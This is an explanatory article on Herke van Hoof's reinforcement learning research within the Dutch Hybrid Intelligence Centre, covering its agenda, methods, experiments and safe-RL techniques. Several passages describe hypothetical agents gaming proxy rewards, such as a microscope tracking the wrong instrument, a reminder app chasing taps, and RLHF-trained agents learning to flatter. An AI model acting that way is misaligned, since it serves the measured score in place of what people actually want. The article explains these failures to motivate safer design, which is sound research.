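# Herke van Hoof's contribution to the Hybrid Intelligence research agenda on human–AI collaboration

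## The Hybrid Intelligence programme and van Hoof's part in it

Herke van Hoof is an associate professor at the University of Amsterdam who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. In 2020 he and 25 co-authors published a paper in *Computer*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society, that set out a research agenda for "hybrid intelligence", meaning AI that works with people and extends what they can do instead of replacing them. The agenda belongs to the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a ten-year research programme run by a group of Dutch universities. Van Hoof has since supervised researchers connected with the Centre, written papers with them and helped to organise graduate courses on the subject. His field matters to the programme because a learning agent pursues whatever its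 reward measures, so an agent that works with people needs a reward that reflects what they want.

### The Centre

The money comes from the Gravitation programme of NWO, the Dutch Research Council, which funds large consortia for fundamental research. When NWO announced the awards in August 2019, the University of Groningen (2019) put the sum for hybrid intelligence at €19.0 million. The launch notice, Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched*, gives €20 million over ten years, and the Centre has continued to use that figure. The official dates also differ. Twente lists the project as running from 2019 to 2029, while Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre* gives 2020 as the start, presumably because one counts from the award and the other from the first year of work.

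Six universities founded the Centre: VU Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, according to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*, bringing the current total to seven. Some accounts still give six, including VU Amsterdam's *Hybrid Intelligence*, which lists only the founders.

The Hybrid Intelligence programme had 50 faculty members about halfway through, according to *Hybrid Intelligence*, a set of slides by its director, Frank van Harmelen. A first cohort of 30 PhD students and postdocs ran from 2020 to 2023 and a second of 20 from 2023 to 2026, with 25 more hires planned for 2025 to 2028.

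### What the agenda asks for

*A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet et al., 2020) defines hybrid intelligence as the combination of human and machine intelligence, in which machines augment people instead of replacing them and the two together reach goals that neither could reach alone. The last condition is the most demanding, because it excludes any assistant that would do just as well without its human partner.

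Akata and colleagues base their case for the programme on the weaknesses of both people and AI. People handle probabilities badly, favour the short term and seek evidence for what they already believe. AI systems of 2020 could match experts within a narrow range, but users were liable to trust them outside it, "with potentially catastrophic consequences". The paper also criticises companies and governments for deploying AI systems without designing them for fairness, accountability or transparency. It links this lack of alignment with human values to fake news, ethnic violence stoked on social media and election manipulation. Akata and colleagues want machines to challenge people's thinking without taking charge.

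From there they derive four challenges, which the Centre abbreviates to CARE and uses as its research lines.

*Collaborative* hybrid intelligence concerns teamwork. A machine partner needs a theory of mind, which is a model of what people believe and want, including what they believe about the machine. It also has to negotiate, delegate and divide tasks with people, who, unlike software agents, may refuse a program's orders. Usually a human corrects a learning system, but Akata and colleagues want the machine to help the human as well.

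*Adaptive* hybrid intelligence is about systems that keep learning from people and from their surroundings after they have gone into use.

*Responsible* hybrid intelligence covers ethics and law. It includes reasoning about who is liable when a system causes harm and how designers can turn an abstract value such as privacy into a concrete requirement. It also includes reasoning by the systems themselves, about which Akata and colleagues are more tentative. They ask whether machines can grasp ethics at all and whose ethics machines should follow, and they describe one approach in which users tell the system their norms while it is running.

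*Explainable* hybrid intelligence is the study of how people and machines can make their decisions clear to each other. Everyday explanations are contrastive, because someone who asks why a system did one thing usually wants to know why it did not do another. They are also selective, because people give only one or two causes from a long chain. How good an explanation is depends on what the listener already believes.

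The examples are a classroom robot that helps a child with learning difficulties, a robot dog that keeps a teenage leukaemia patient company in hospital, and a virtual assistant that searches the literature for a pharmaceutical scientist. Akata and colleagues call the early versions preliminary.

### The adaptive challenge

Of the four lines, the adaptive one is closest to van Hoof's field. It starts from the premise that people join and leave teams, tasks change, preferences shift and resources run out, so nobody can define a system's competences before it goes into use. Akata and colleagues conclude that a hybrid system would not function at all without the ability to adapt.

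Dalibor Vasilic, a microsurgeon at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, works with a robotic microscope. Van Harmelen's slides quote his complaint about it from 2022, "It doesn't adapt to me, I have to adapt to it". The microscope had no information about the surgeon's plan or what it should do next.

The agenda puts five research questions under this heading:

- How can the interaction in a mixed group of people and machines improve learning, for instance when a system communicates its intent, or asks for complex feedback and makes use of it?
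- How can a learning system respect societal, legal, ethical, safety and resource constraints that may come as explicit symbolic rules?
- How can it cope with new preferences, environments, tasks and resources without relearning everything each time?
- How can the learning mechanism itself change, on the strength of experience and human guidance, so that it learns better in a fast-moving setting?
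- How can the flexibility of machine learning go together with the precision and readability of symbolic knowledge, that is, facts and rules written in a form that people can inspect?

Partial answers existed in 2020. Multitask learning trains models to handle a range of tasks, transfer learning applies a model from one task to another, and metalearning uses a collection of solved tasks to find a strategy for solving new ones quickly. Researchers had also built robot controllers that adjust to their environment and search engines that adjust to a user's current preferences. According to Akata and colleagues, there was still no method that combined such techniques with learning from data streams or dialogue, and no system that reasoned about which way of learning suited the situation.

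The phrase "reinforcement learning" does not appear in the paper, but the adaptive section mentions reward functions and exploration, two terms from that field that need some background.

### How reinforcement learning works

An engineer might want the microscope in the earlier example to learn. At every moment the learning program, or agent, is in some *state*, made up of the positions of the microscope and the instruments and whatever else the sensors pick up. It chooses an *action*, such as moving left or zooming in. The state then changes, partly by chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent learns by improving its policy.

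A reinforcement learning agent has to discover which actions work by trying them, without being told which one was correct, and the reward for an action may come only much later. Trial-and-error search and delayed reward are the method's two most important distinguishing features, according to the *Introduction* to the field's standard textbook.

Since rewards arrive over time, the agent needs a way to add them up. Höpner, Tiddi and van Hoof (2022), in *Leveraging class abstraction for commonsense reinforcement learning via residual policy gradient methods*, use the standard one, called the *discounted return*:

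$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \gamma^3 R_3 + \cdots$$

Here $R_0$ is the reward at the first step, $R_1$ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, normally between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.90 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The same policy can produce a different return each time because outcomes are partly random, so the agent looks for the policy with the highest average return.

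Human wishes enter this formula almost entirely through $R$, though the discount factor also reflects them a little because it sets how patient the agent is. A surgeon's preferences, a hospital's rules and a patient's safety affect the result only if someone has turned them into reward or restricted the agent in some other way. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, advise that a goal should state what to achieve but not how. They also ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

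The drawback of this flexibility is that an agent can maximise its score without doing what people want. If the engineer rewards the microscope for keeping the moving instrument in the centre of the picture, it will follow a needle that an assistant carries to the tray, away from the wound. This kind of error is hard to avoid in a team with people, because they have never put much of what they want from a partner into words, let alone numbers.

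### Constraints and changing preferences

An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes take bad actions. Akata and colleagues describe an inherent tension between making hybrid systems adaptive and keeping them safe and reliable. Some adaptations would endanger the system or its surroundings, and others would be ethically or socially unacceptable, so adaptivity needs limits. They list three places to set these limits in a single sentence, without ranking them, though the choice matters a good deal in practice.

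A designer can write the limit into the reward function, or into the loss function, the error score that other kinds of machine learning try to minimise. The microscope would lose points whenever it came too close to the patient. This is easy to build, but the best policy will still break the limit if doing so gains more than the penalty takes away. The agent also learns the limit mostly by breaking it, which is a problem when even one violation is unacceptable.

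The limit can also be a symbolic rule, such as a minimum distance that a separate piece of software enforces whatever the agent has learned. The rule holds even when breaking it would earn a high reward, and a surgeon or a lawyer can read it. But someone has to write the rule, and the system has to recognise when it applies. Both are simple for a minimum distance but not for "respect the patient's privacy", which is roughly where the agenda's question about symbolic constraints becomes difficult.

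The remaining place is exploration, when the agent tries actions whose results it does not yet know. A designer can confine exploration to a region known to be safe, which protects people while the agent is still learning and least reliable. If the region is too small, however, the agent may never discover better behaviour outside it.

A designer can use all three together, and would ideally use at least two for a machine that moves above an open wound.

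To handle changing preferences, Akata and colleagues point to multiobjective methods, which use several reward functions, one for each desirable feature of a solution. One function might score how well the microscope keeps the wound in view and another how little it moves. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, $R = w_1R_1 + w_2R_2$. If the surgeon decides halfway through an operation that a steady picture now matters more than a perfectly centred one, the weight $w_2$ goes up and the two reward functions stay the same. The agent may still have to search for the best policy under the new weights, but it need not learn from scratch what "steady" means. Somebody still has to notice that the surgeon's preference has changed, and by how much, so the approach depends on communication between person and machine.

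Adaptation also makes a system harder to explain. If data, settings and competences all change during use, the reason for an earlier decision may be lost. Akata and colleagues therefore want the system to record its changes, so that people can trace a decision back to the moment it was made.

### Van Hoof's part

Van Hoof studied artificial intelligence in Groningen, completed his PhD at TU Darmstadt in 2016 under the robotics researcher Jan Peters, and was a postdoc at McGill University in Montreal before he came to Amsterdam. His University of Amsterdam site lists his interest as modular reinforcement learning. He writes that because reinforcement learning is very general, its algorithms tend to be "extremely data-hungry". He aims to exploit structure so that an agent can share information between tasks and use prior knowledge, "to learn more with less data". An earlier biography, ELLIIT's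 *Herke van Hoof*, describes the same aim but emphasises prior knowledge, with symbolic knowledge as one example.

He does not present this as a programme for human–AI collaboration, and much of his published work, which ranges from vehicle routing to MRI scans, has little to do with it. But it is plausibly connected, because any agent that learns from a particular person has to manage with little experience. A simulated game can supply millions of attempts, while a surgeon would not sit through a thousand failed ones. The agenda's aim of building systems that need not relearn everything after each change is partly an aim to learn from less experience.

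It is impossible to tell how much of the agenda is van Hoof's own work, because the paper lists its authors alphabetically and attributes no section to anyone. Its statements are best read as the joint position of all 26 authors. The adaptive section fits his field, which is only weak evidence that he wrote it. Holger Hoos and Max Welling, both professors of machine learning, also signed the paper, and the section gives as much room to the automatic selection of learning algorithms as to anything about rewards. Van Hoof is also not among the grant applicants listed by the University of Groningen, which names van Harmelen as main applicant and five co-applicants, two of them from the University of Amsterdam.

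His role since then is easier to document. The 2022 paper with Niklas Höpner and Ilaria Tiddi, on giving agents common-sense knowledge, acknowledges part-funding from the Centre and cites the agenda. Höpner defended his doctoral thesis in March 2026, with van Hoof as supervisor and Tiddi as co-supervisor (University of Amsterdam, *Algorithms for Knowledge-Guided Sequential Decision-Making*, 2026). Floris den Hengst, a postdoc in the Centre, has worked with van Hoof and Annette ten Teije of VU Amsterdam on reinforcement learning for decisions about patients. Van Hoof also worked with Frans Oliehoek, another of the agenda's authors, and others on a 2024 paper about agents that lead and follow one another.

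He has also recruited for the programme. In 2025 he advertised a PhD position within the Centre on robots that learn from flexible human input, with Kim Baraka of VU Amsterdam as main supervisor and himself as co-supervisor. A news post on his University of Amsterdam site has a similar call, with Maryam Alimardani, for a student to improve human–robot collaboration through brain–computer interfaces. Both students were to be based at VU Amsterdam, so van Hoof is the second supervisor on these projects and contributes the reinforcement learning expertise.

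Van Hoof has tied his field to the agenda most openly in his teaching. In *2-day graduate course on "adaptive hybrid intelligence"*, van Hoof (2023) described the subject of a 2023 course for PhD students as training agents "to assist or collaborate with people". A second course followed in October 2025. In its announcement, *SIKS course on Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Hybrid Intelligence*, Acar, Wang and van Hoof wrote that using a reinforcement learning agent as an assistant or collaborator "raises specific challenges". The programme covered topics ranging from safety constraints to learning from human feedback.

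Van Hoof is not known to have given his own view of AI safety or human–AI collaboration in any talk or interview, so his position has to be inferred from the research and from the material he chose for students.

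## Using human knowledge and instructions

A robot that tidies a kitchen could learn by trial and error where everything goes, but it would make many mistakes first, such as putting the milk in the cupboard. People can help it avoid most of these mistakes by giving it general knowledge, for instance that dairy products belong in the fridge, or by showing it what they mean by an instruction. Van Hoof has worked on both approaches with Niklas Höpner and Ilaria Tiddi, in a 2022 paper on common-sense knowledge and a 2025 paper on instructions.

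Höpner and colleagues draw the motivation for their 2022 paper from the agenda, citing it when they argue that interesting interaction with people requires machines to have "prior knowledge not learnable from experience". The Centre also funded part of the 2025 paper, which does not cite the agenda.

### From objects to classes

Someone who has never seen a papaya will still group it with other fruit, but an agent that represents objects only as separate symbols has no basis for doing so. The 2022 method gets this information from a *knowledge graph*, a database of facts stored as links between things, such as "apple is a kind of fruit". Other researchers had already given agents parts of ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts, but this helped only when someone had picked the facts to suit the game. Höpner and colleagues wanted knowledge that a program could extract by itself and reuse across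 games, so they kept only the links from things to their classes.

These links form a tree, with the objects as leaves and the catch-all class "entity" as the root. A simplified branch runs from apple to fruit to food to entity. The program replaces the objects in a state with their classes, then those classes with broader ones, and so on. If a state $s$ is a set of things $e$, one step looks like this:

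$$\phi(s) = \{\text{parent}(e) : e \in s\}$$

Branches differ in length, so at each step only the things at the deepest remaining level move up. After one step, a kitchen with an apple and a kitchen with a pear are the same state, a kitchen with a fruit. This is *state abstraction*, which means treating situations as the same when their differences should not matter to the decision.

Sometimes the differences matter. A banana is a fruit, but many people keep bananas out of the fridge. The agent therefore keeps every version of the state, from the most specific to the most general, and has to learn how much to rely on each.

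### Adding up the levels

Let $s_1$ be the state with the actual objects and $s_n$ the most abstract version. Each level $k$ has its own neural network $f_k$, with its own parameters $\theta_k$, which gives every action a score. The policy at level $i$ adds up the scores from that level and all the more abstract ones, and turns the totals into probabilities:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{k=i}^{n} f_k(s_k, a)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\sum_{k=i}^{n} f_k(s_k, b)\right)}$$

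The agent acts on $\pi_1$, which uses all the levels.

Suppose there are two levels and the agent picks up a papaya, which never appeared in training. For fruit, the class-level network gives "fridge" a score of 2 and "cupboard" a score of 0. If the object-level network gives both places 0, the probability of "fridge" is $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$, or about 0.88.

But the object-level scores are not guaranteed to be zero, because a neural network produces a score for any input, including inputs absent from its training data. If those scores are −1 for the fridge and 2 for the cupboard, the totals are 1 and 2, and the probability of the fridge drops to about 0.27. The papaya will probably end up in the cupboard, even though the agent's knowledge about fruit is as good as before.

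The harm from these arbitrary scores depends on how the networks are trained. The simplest method, which Höpner and colleagues call the sum approach, trains all the networks together on the combined policy. The object-level network can then memorise the right place for every training object. This earns full reward during training and leaves nothing for the class level to learn, so the agent has little to guide it when it encounters a new object.

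Their alternative is the *residual policy gradient*. Policy gradient methods adjust a network's parameters so that actions followed by a high return $G$ become more likely. The residual version does this separately for each level, and moves the parameters of level $i$ in the direction

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\Bigl[\,G \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

Each gradient is taken with respect to $\theta_i$, the parameters of a single network. The most abstract network therefore learns as if it had to choose the action alone. The network below it treats those scores as fixed and learns only a correction to them, as does the network at each further level down to the objects.

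With a return of 1, the gradient on the chosen action's score equals 1 minus that action's current probability. Suppose the object level has memorised that apples go in the fridge, so the combined policy gives the fridge a probability of 0.99, while the class level has learned nothing and would give it 0.5. The gradient on the class level is then only 0.01 under the sum approach, but 0.5 under the residual approach, which ignores the object level when updating the class level. Once the class level can handle apples by itself, the object level has little left to learn about them, and its scores can stay small. It can still learn exceptions. For example, if the class level gives putting a banana in the fridge a score of 2, an object-level score of −4 would lower the total to −2 and the probability to 0.12.

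The method makes one approximation. The agent always acts on the full policy, so the abstract networks learn from actions they would not necessarily have chosen. Höpner and colleagues note this but do not correct for it.

### The household game

Höpner and colleagues first tested both approaches on an artificial problem in which they controlled how well an object's class predicted the right action. When the class always predicted the right action, both approaches learned as fast as an agent that saw only the right class, and performed as well on new objects. When the researchers made the right action random in half of the cases, both approaches did worse on new objects, but the sum approach's performance fell more.

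The more realistic test was Textworld Commonsense, a text game in which an agent has 50 steps to put objects where people would expect to find them. It gets a reward of 1 for each correct placement. The researchers used houses with two rooms, two misplaced objects and three objects already in the right place. They raised the number of training games from 5 to 90 so the agent would meet many objects of each class, which suits their method. They trained each version ten times from different random starting points, or seeds. The table gives average reward as a share of the maximum. The WordNet rows use classes from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words.

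| Knowledge | Reward, familiar objects | Reward, unseen objects | Steps, unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classes | 0.91 | 0.85 | 29.4 |
| ConceptNet facts about where things are | 0.90 | 0.86 | 28.7 |
| WordNet classes, sum approach | 0.88 | 0.87 | 26.2 |
| WordNet classes, residual approach | 0.93 | 0.94 | 24.0 |
| Hand-made classes, residual approach | 0.96 | 0.96 | 20.0 |

The agent lost reward on unseen objects when it had no classes, but not when it used WordNet classes with the residual approach. The sum approach also used WordNet classes but collapsed in some training runs, so its standard deviation on unseen objects was 0.17, compared with 0.02 for the residual approach. With hand-made classes, both approaches reached 0.96. The residual gradient therefore seems to matter mainly when the classes are messy, as they are in any graph that nobody has prepared for the task.

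The agent also learned faster with the extra networks, needing up to about 20 fewer episodes out of a total of 100, which is a real saving if a person has to sit through them. The networks take more computing time, but after the same number of minutes the agent's reward was no lower than without them.

The objects were "unseen" only in the sense that they were new to the agent. Nearly all of them were in WordNet, which lacked only 2 of the game's 148 objects. An object missing from WordNet goes directly under "entity" in the graph, which gives the agent no information about where to put it.

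### Where the classes failed

Classes from two other graphs made learning worse, particularly with the residual approach. In DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia, the program often matched a word to the wrong entry and so grouped unrelated objects. ConceptNet gives one object several overlapping classes. An airplane, for example, is an "aircraft", a "heavier-than-air craft" and a "fixed-wing aircraft". The program averaged the numerical representations of these classes, so two similar objects could end up with quite different averages. The residual approach is probably more exposed to such errors because it makes the agent learn from the classes first.

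The method also helped little in Wordcraft, a game in which the agent combines ingredients to make a target object. Word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, generalised better to new targets than classes did, and adding classes to them did not improve generalisation further. Few of the game's recipes follow a class rule. One that does combines a bird with something like a machine to make an airplane, and there the trained agent chose correctly using the classes "vertebrate" and "machine".

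When Höpner and colleagues cut the share of possible targets in training from 80% to 10%, the ranking reversed and the agent with word embeddings generalised worst. They suggest that embeddings contain accidental patterns that a learner can exploit in a small set of examples but that do not hold elsewhere. If so, classes are most useful when examples are scarce, as they would be for an agent that learns from one person.

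### Common sense after language models

Language models now learn a great deal of common sense from text, without a hand-written class tree. This has overturned the 2022 paper's premise, fair at the time, that common sense is "hard to obtain for purely data-driven methods".

In *TALES*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had 34 language models play 122 text games with no training on them and almost no advice beyond aiming for a high score. The ALFWorld games are household tasks, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. OpenAI's o3 scores 88.3% on them in the ranking on the project's website, Microsoft's *tale suite*. The collection includes only one Textworld Commonsense game, on which most of the stronger models scored about 50 out of 100. One game is little evidence of a weakness, and the models are from 2025 or earlier.

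Something similar happened with games like Wordcraft. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) tested models on Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Within 500 turns, people found 42 elements on average, GPT-4o found 35 and o1 found 177. Part of o1's lead may come from text about the game in its training data, but the method in the 2022 paper was also meant to give a player prior knowledge of the world, by other means.

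Researchers now also extract knowledge from language models. The robot in *LLM-GROP* (2025) arranges objects using common sense extracted from a language model. A survey, *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), describes proposals to have language models build or enrich knowledge graphs, and *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) extracts a graph of cultural common sense from language models. *Navigating Semantic Relations* (2025) uses ConceptNet to test the models' abstract common sense and warns that it can lack robustness.

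The 2022 experiments are therefore mostly of historical interest as a way to give a machine common sense. The residual idea may last longer, because it does not depend on where the general knowledge comes from. An agent that starts from a language model's guess about fruit would still have to learn what is different in a particular kitchen. A person can also read a class tree and correct a wrong link, which is much harder with a neural network's parameters.

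### Finding instructions in long recordings

The 2025 paper deals with agents that follow instructions such as "go to the red ball". It uses *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour instead of seeking reward. The method doesn't need a hand-written reward function, but it does need instructions paired with recordings of an agent carrying them out. These pairs take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to mark where each piece of behaviour starts and ends and describe it. Long unlabelled recordings are much easier to collect, such as gameplay videos and sessions in which people steer a robot by remote control with no task except to play.

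In *Data Augmentation for Instruction Following Policies via Trajectory Segmentation*, Hoepner (spelled Höpner in earlier papers), Tiddi and van Hoof (2025) turn such recordings into extra training pairs. Their method, Play Segmentation, learns from a small set of labelled pieces, then cuts the long recordings into further pieces and labels them. One of the model's two outputs estimates the probability that a stretch of recording contains exactly one complete instruction, and the other picks the instruction from a fixed list.

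Training the first output requires negative examples, because every labelled piece covers a complete instruction and a model trained only on these could predict "complete" every time. Hoepner and colleagues make negative examples by shortening or extending each labelled piece, or by shifting the whole window earlier or later. If the instruction is to pick up a block, a piece that stops before the gripper closes becomes an example of "incomplete". The labelling output trains only on the original pieces, because the altered ones have no correct label.

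The program then has to find the best way to cut a whole recording. Let $p(i,t)$ be the model's probability that a piece starting at step $i$ is complete at step $t$. The piece runs from $i$ to exactly $t$ if it is incomplete at every step in between and complete at the last:

$$q(i,t) = p(i,t) \prod_{i<s<t} \bigl(1 - p(i,s)\bigr)$$

A recording of only 30 steps allows $2^{29}$ different sets of cuts, more than 500 million. Dynamic programming, a technique that builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones, makes it unnecessary to try them all. If $B(t)$ is the log-probability of the best way to cut the first $t$ steps, and $B(0) = 0$, then

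$$B(t) = \max_{i<t} \bigl[B(i) + \log q(i,t)\bigr]$$

Whatever the last piece is, the steps before it should be cut in the best way, which the program has already worked out. For a six-step recording with $q(0,3) = 0.6$, $q(3,6) = 0.5$ and $q(0,6) = 0.1$, cutting after step 3 is better than keeping one long piece, because the cut has a probability of 0.30 and the single piece has a probability of 0.1. The computation still grows with the cube of the recording's length, so the program processes long recordings one window at a time. If the last piece in a window looks unfinished, the next window starts at the beginning of that piece.

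### What the extra examples were worth

Hoepner and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings. In BabyAI, an agent moves around a grid to reach the object named in the instruction, and the score is the share of tasks it solves. In CALVIN, a robot arm handles blocks, doors and switches on a table. It receives five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes before its first failure. The researchers kept 10% of the labels in BabyAI and 25% in CALVIN, then added pieces from the recordings until the training set reached its original size. They compared the method with UnLoc and TriDet, two existing methods for finding actions in video.

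| Training data | BabyAI | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|
| Starting labels only | 0.544 | 1.230 |
| Plus random pieces | 0.053 | 1.169 |
| Plus pieces from TriDet | 0.261 | 1.394 |
| Plus pieces from UnLoc | 0.583 | 1.315 |
| Plus pieces from Play Segmentation | 0.702 | 1.477 |
| More real labels (25% in BabyAI, 50% in CALVIN) | 0.645 | 1.411 |
| All real labels | 0.907 | 1.698 |

Policies trained using Play Segmentation performed at least as well as policies trained on twice as much labelled data. In BabyAI, Play Segmentation outperformed a policy trained with two and a half times as many labels. In CALVIN, its lead was smaller than the variation between the four training runs, so it is safer to say that it matched the policy it was compared with.

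With random pieces, the BabyAI agent went from solving more than half of its tasks to about one in twenty. BabyAI instructions vary a lot in length, so a random piece often contains half an instruction or several, and the labelling model labels it anyway. Random pieces made little difference in CALVIN, where every instruction takes between 32 and 64 steps. Hoepner and colleagues also tried correctly cut pieces with labels from the same labelling model, which scored 0.843 and 1.679. Most of the remaining gap therefore comes from the choice of pieces rather than a weak labelling model.

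In BabyAI the researchers could check the program's cuts and labels against a record. About 83% of the cuts were in the right place, but the program found only 63% of the true ones, so it tended to leave pieces too long. Only 52% of the labels agreed with the record. That figure is a lower bound, since an agent on its way to a red key may pass a yellow ball and complete two instructions at once. CALVIN has no such record, and neither would a real project. The program also found some CALVIN tasks far more often than others, and the policy tended to improve most on those.

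In CALVIN, people steer the robot and write the labels, but only before training starts. A program generates BabyAI's demonstrations. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2025 one tests an agent in live collaboration with a person, who might interrupt it, rephrase a request or want something unusual. The household game rewards putting an object where a normal household would keep it, so an agent that learned its owner's habit of keeping tomatoes on the windowsill would lose points. The instruction follower has a fixed list of commands and cannot ask what someone meant or judge whether it should obey. Hoepner and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their ethical statement, where they name incorrect execution and misuse as the main risks and concede that a better instruction follower is easier to misuse.

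### One planner for several agents

In a related paper, *Making Universal Policies Universal*, also supported by the Centre, Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) study whether agents with different abilities can learn from each other's recordings. They train one shared planner that takes an instruction and predicts what the agent should observe over the next three steps. A small separate model for each agent then predicts which actions would produce those observations. A person could inspect the plan before the agent moves, though the experiments do not test whether this helps.

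The experiments again used agents in BabyAI. For example, one could not turn left and another could move diagonally. When the planner received a list of each agent's possible actions, pooling the recordings of six agents raised the success rate from 0.627 to 0.892 in a task with distracting objects. For two agents that were not in the training data, the success rate was only 0.541, below the 0.650 they achieved with a small set of their own recordings. Training on 6,595 kinds of agent, with no more data overall, raised the success rate for new agents to 0.906. That much variety is easy to create in a grid world, where a new agent is just another combination of 18 actions, but no robotics laboratory has thousands of different robots to record.

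## Learning from human feedback within safety limits

Van Hoof worked on an app that reminds people to exercise, and his team chose to reward runs and walks. Taps on the notification are easy to count, but an agent rewarded for taps would learn to send whatever people like to open, whether or not anyone went for a run. Runs are a better measure, although the agent would still be rewarded if a reminder led an injured user to run.

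The same problem arises in medicine, where the stakes are higher. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue that writing the reward function is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning in clinical decisions, because health care, unlike a game, has no natural score.

In October 2025, van Hoof organised a course with Erman Acar and Shihan Wang. It included sessions on learning rewards or behaviour from people when a reward is hard to write by hand, pursuing several goals at once, and keeping an agent within safety, ethical or legal limits. Other sessions covered agents that use causal knowledge and groups of learning agents, which can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone.

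### Rewards learned from people

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain people's behaviour, and its classical form assumes that they acted almost optimally. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) states that clinicians often do not, because expertise and hospital protocols vary. Comparisons are easier for people to provide, since someone can often tell which of two results is better without being able to produce either.

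Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually relies on such comparisons. People see two outputs, $A$ and $B$, and pick the better one. A reward model $r$ gives each output a score, and the standard formula turns the two scores into the probability that a person prefers $A$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses $r$ as its reward. There is normally a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, because the scores are unreliable for outputs unlike those that people compared.

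The course applied this to language models and included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below.

RLHF learns what people approve of, which may differ from what is good for them. If people compare reminders at a glance and tend to choose the flattering one over the useful one, the reward model will fit their choices correctly and the agent will learn to flatter. More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this. The formula also hides disagreement. If 60% of people prefer $A$ and 40% prefer $B$, the best-fitting scores differ by about 0.41, and an agent that simply maximises the score will give everyone $A$.

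Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) warn in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* that conventional RLHF methods give no performance guarantees and too often return poor policies. They propose an algorithm that adds a safety test and gives high-confidence guarantees.

### Several goals and firm limits

A weighted sum of rewards, the simplest way to pursue several goals at once, can miss a good compromise. Suppose three reminder policies are scored on exercise and on leaving the user in peace. The first scores 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the third policy always gets 4 and one of the others always gets at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third, even though many users might prefer it. Multi-objective methods can instead compute the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one goal without doing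 worse on another, and let a person choose from it.

Some things should not be open to trade at all. Safe reinforcement learning often separates the reward from a cost that must stay below a limit:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$$

Here $G$ is the return, $C$ is the total cost, such as the number of times a robot comes too close to someone, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. A common algorithm penalizes the cost, raising the penalty while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below it, so the designer does not have to guess the right penalty in advance.

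However, this constraint applies only to an average. If $d$ is one violation per day, a robot that behaves perfectly for nine days and commits ten violations on the tenth is within the limit. The constraint also covers only the finished policy, so it does not protect anyone during training. Wendl et al. (2026) address this problem in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their agent switches to a cautious policy when its own plan looks too risky, and they prove that the method stays safe throughout learning.

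People can also help define the costs. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025) describe earlier methods that learn one model of reward and another of cost, then look for the best policy within the cost limit. These methods work for language models, but in long control tasks the errors in both models build up. In the method that Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, a person acts in a simulator learned from real recordings, so mistakes made there do no physical harm.

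All of these methods enforce only the limits that someone has thought to specify. A robot limited in how often it comes too close to people could still leave a tool on the floor where someone might trip over it, because that doesn't count toward the limit.

### An agent that sends exercise reminders

Van Hoof co-wrote two studies in 2021 on an agent that had to work within a firm limit, and one of them involved real users. Shihan Wang was the first author of both. The money for the user trial came from NWO and SIA, a Dutch funder of applied research, and not from the Centre. They funded it through a separate project, Playful Data-driven Active Urban Living, which gave the PAUL app its name. The trial took place in 2019, before the agenda appeared, and neither paper cites it.

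In *Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application*, Wang, Sporrel and colleagues (2021) had the app decide every hour between 8:00 and 20:00 whether to send a reminder, with a limit of 14 reminders a week. The agent observed the hour, the weekday, whether the user's calendar was free, the time since the last run and the last reminder, and how many reminders it had left. It received a reward of 1 if the user ran or walked before the next decision, and 0 otherwise. Because the agent maximised the total reward for the week, a reminder could also get credit for a run several hours later.

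An agent that learned this from scratch would pester its users for a long time, so the researchers trained it on simulated people first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Adaptive Notifications in Mobile Health Interventions Systems*, built the simulator from about 406,000 runs by more than 10,000 Dutch users of a fitness app, together with weather records and psychological theory. The chance that a simulated user goes for a run is

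$$P(\text{run} \mid c, u, m) = \frac{P(c \mid \text{run})}{P(c)} \, P(\text{run} \mid u, m)$$

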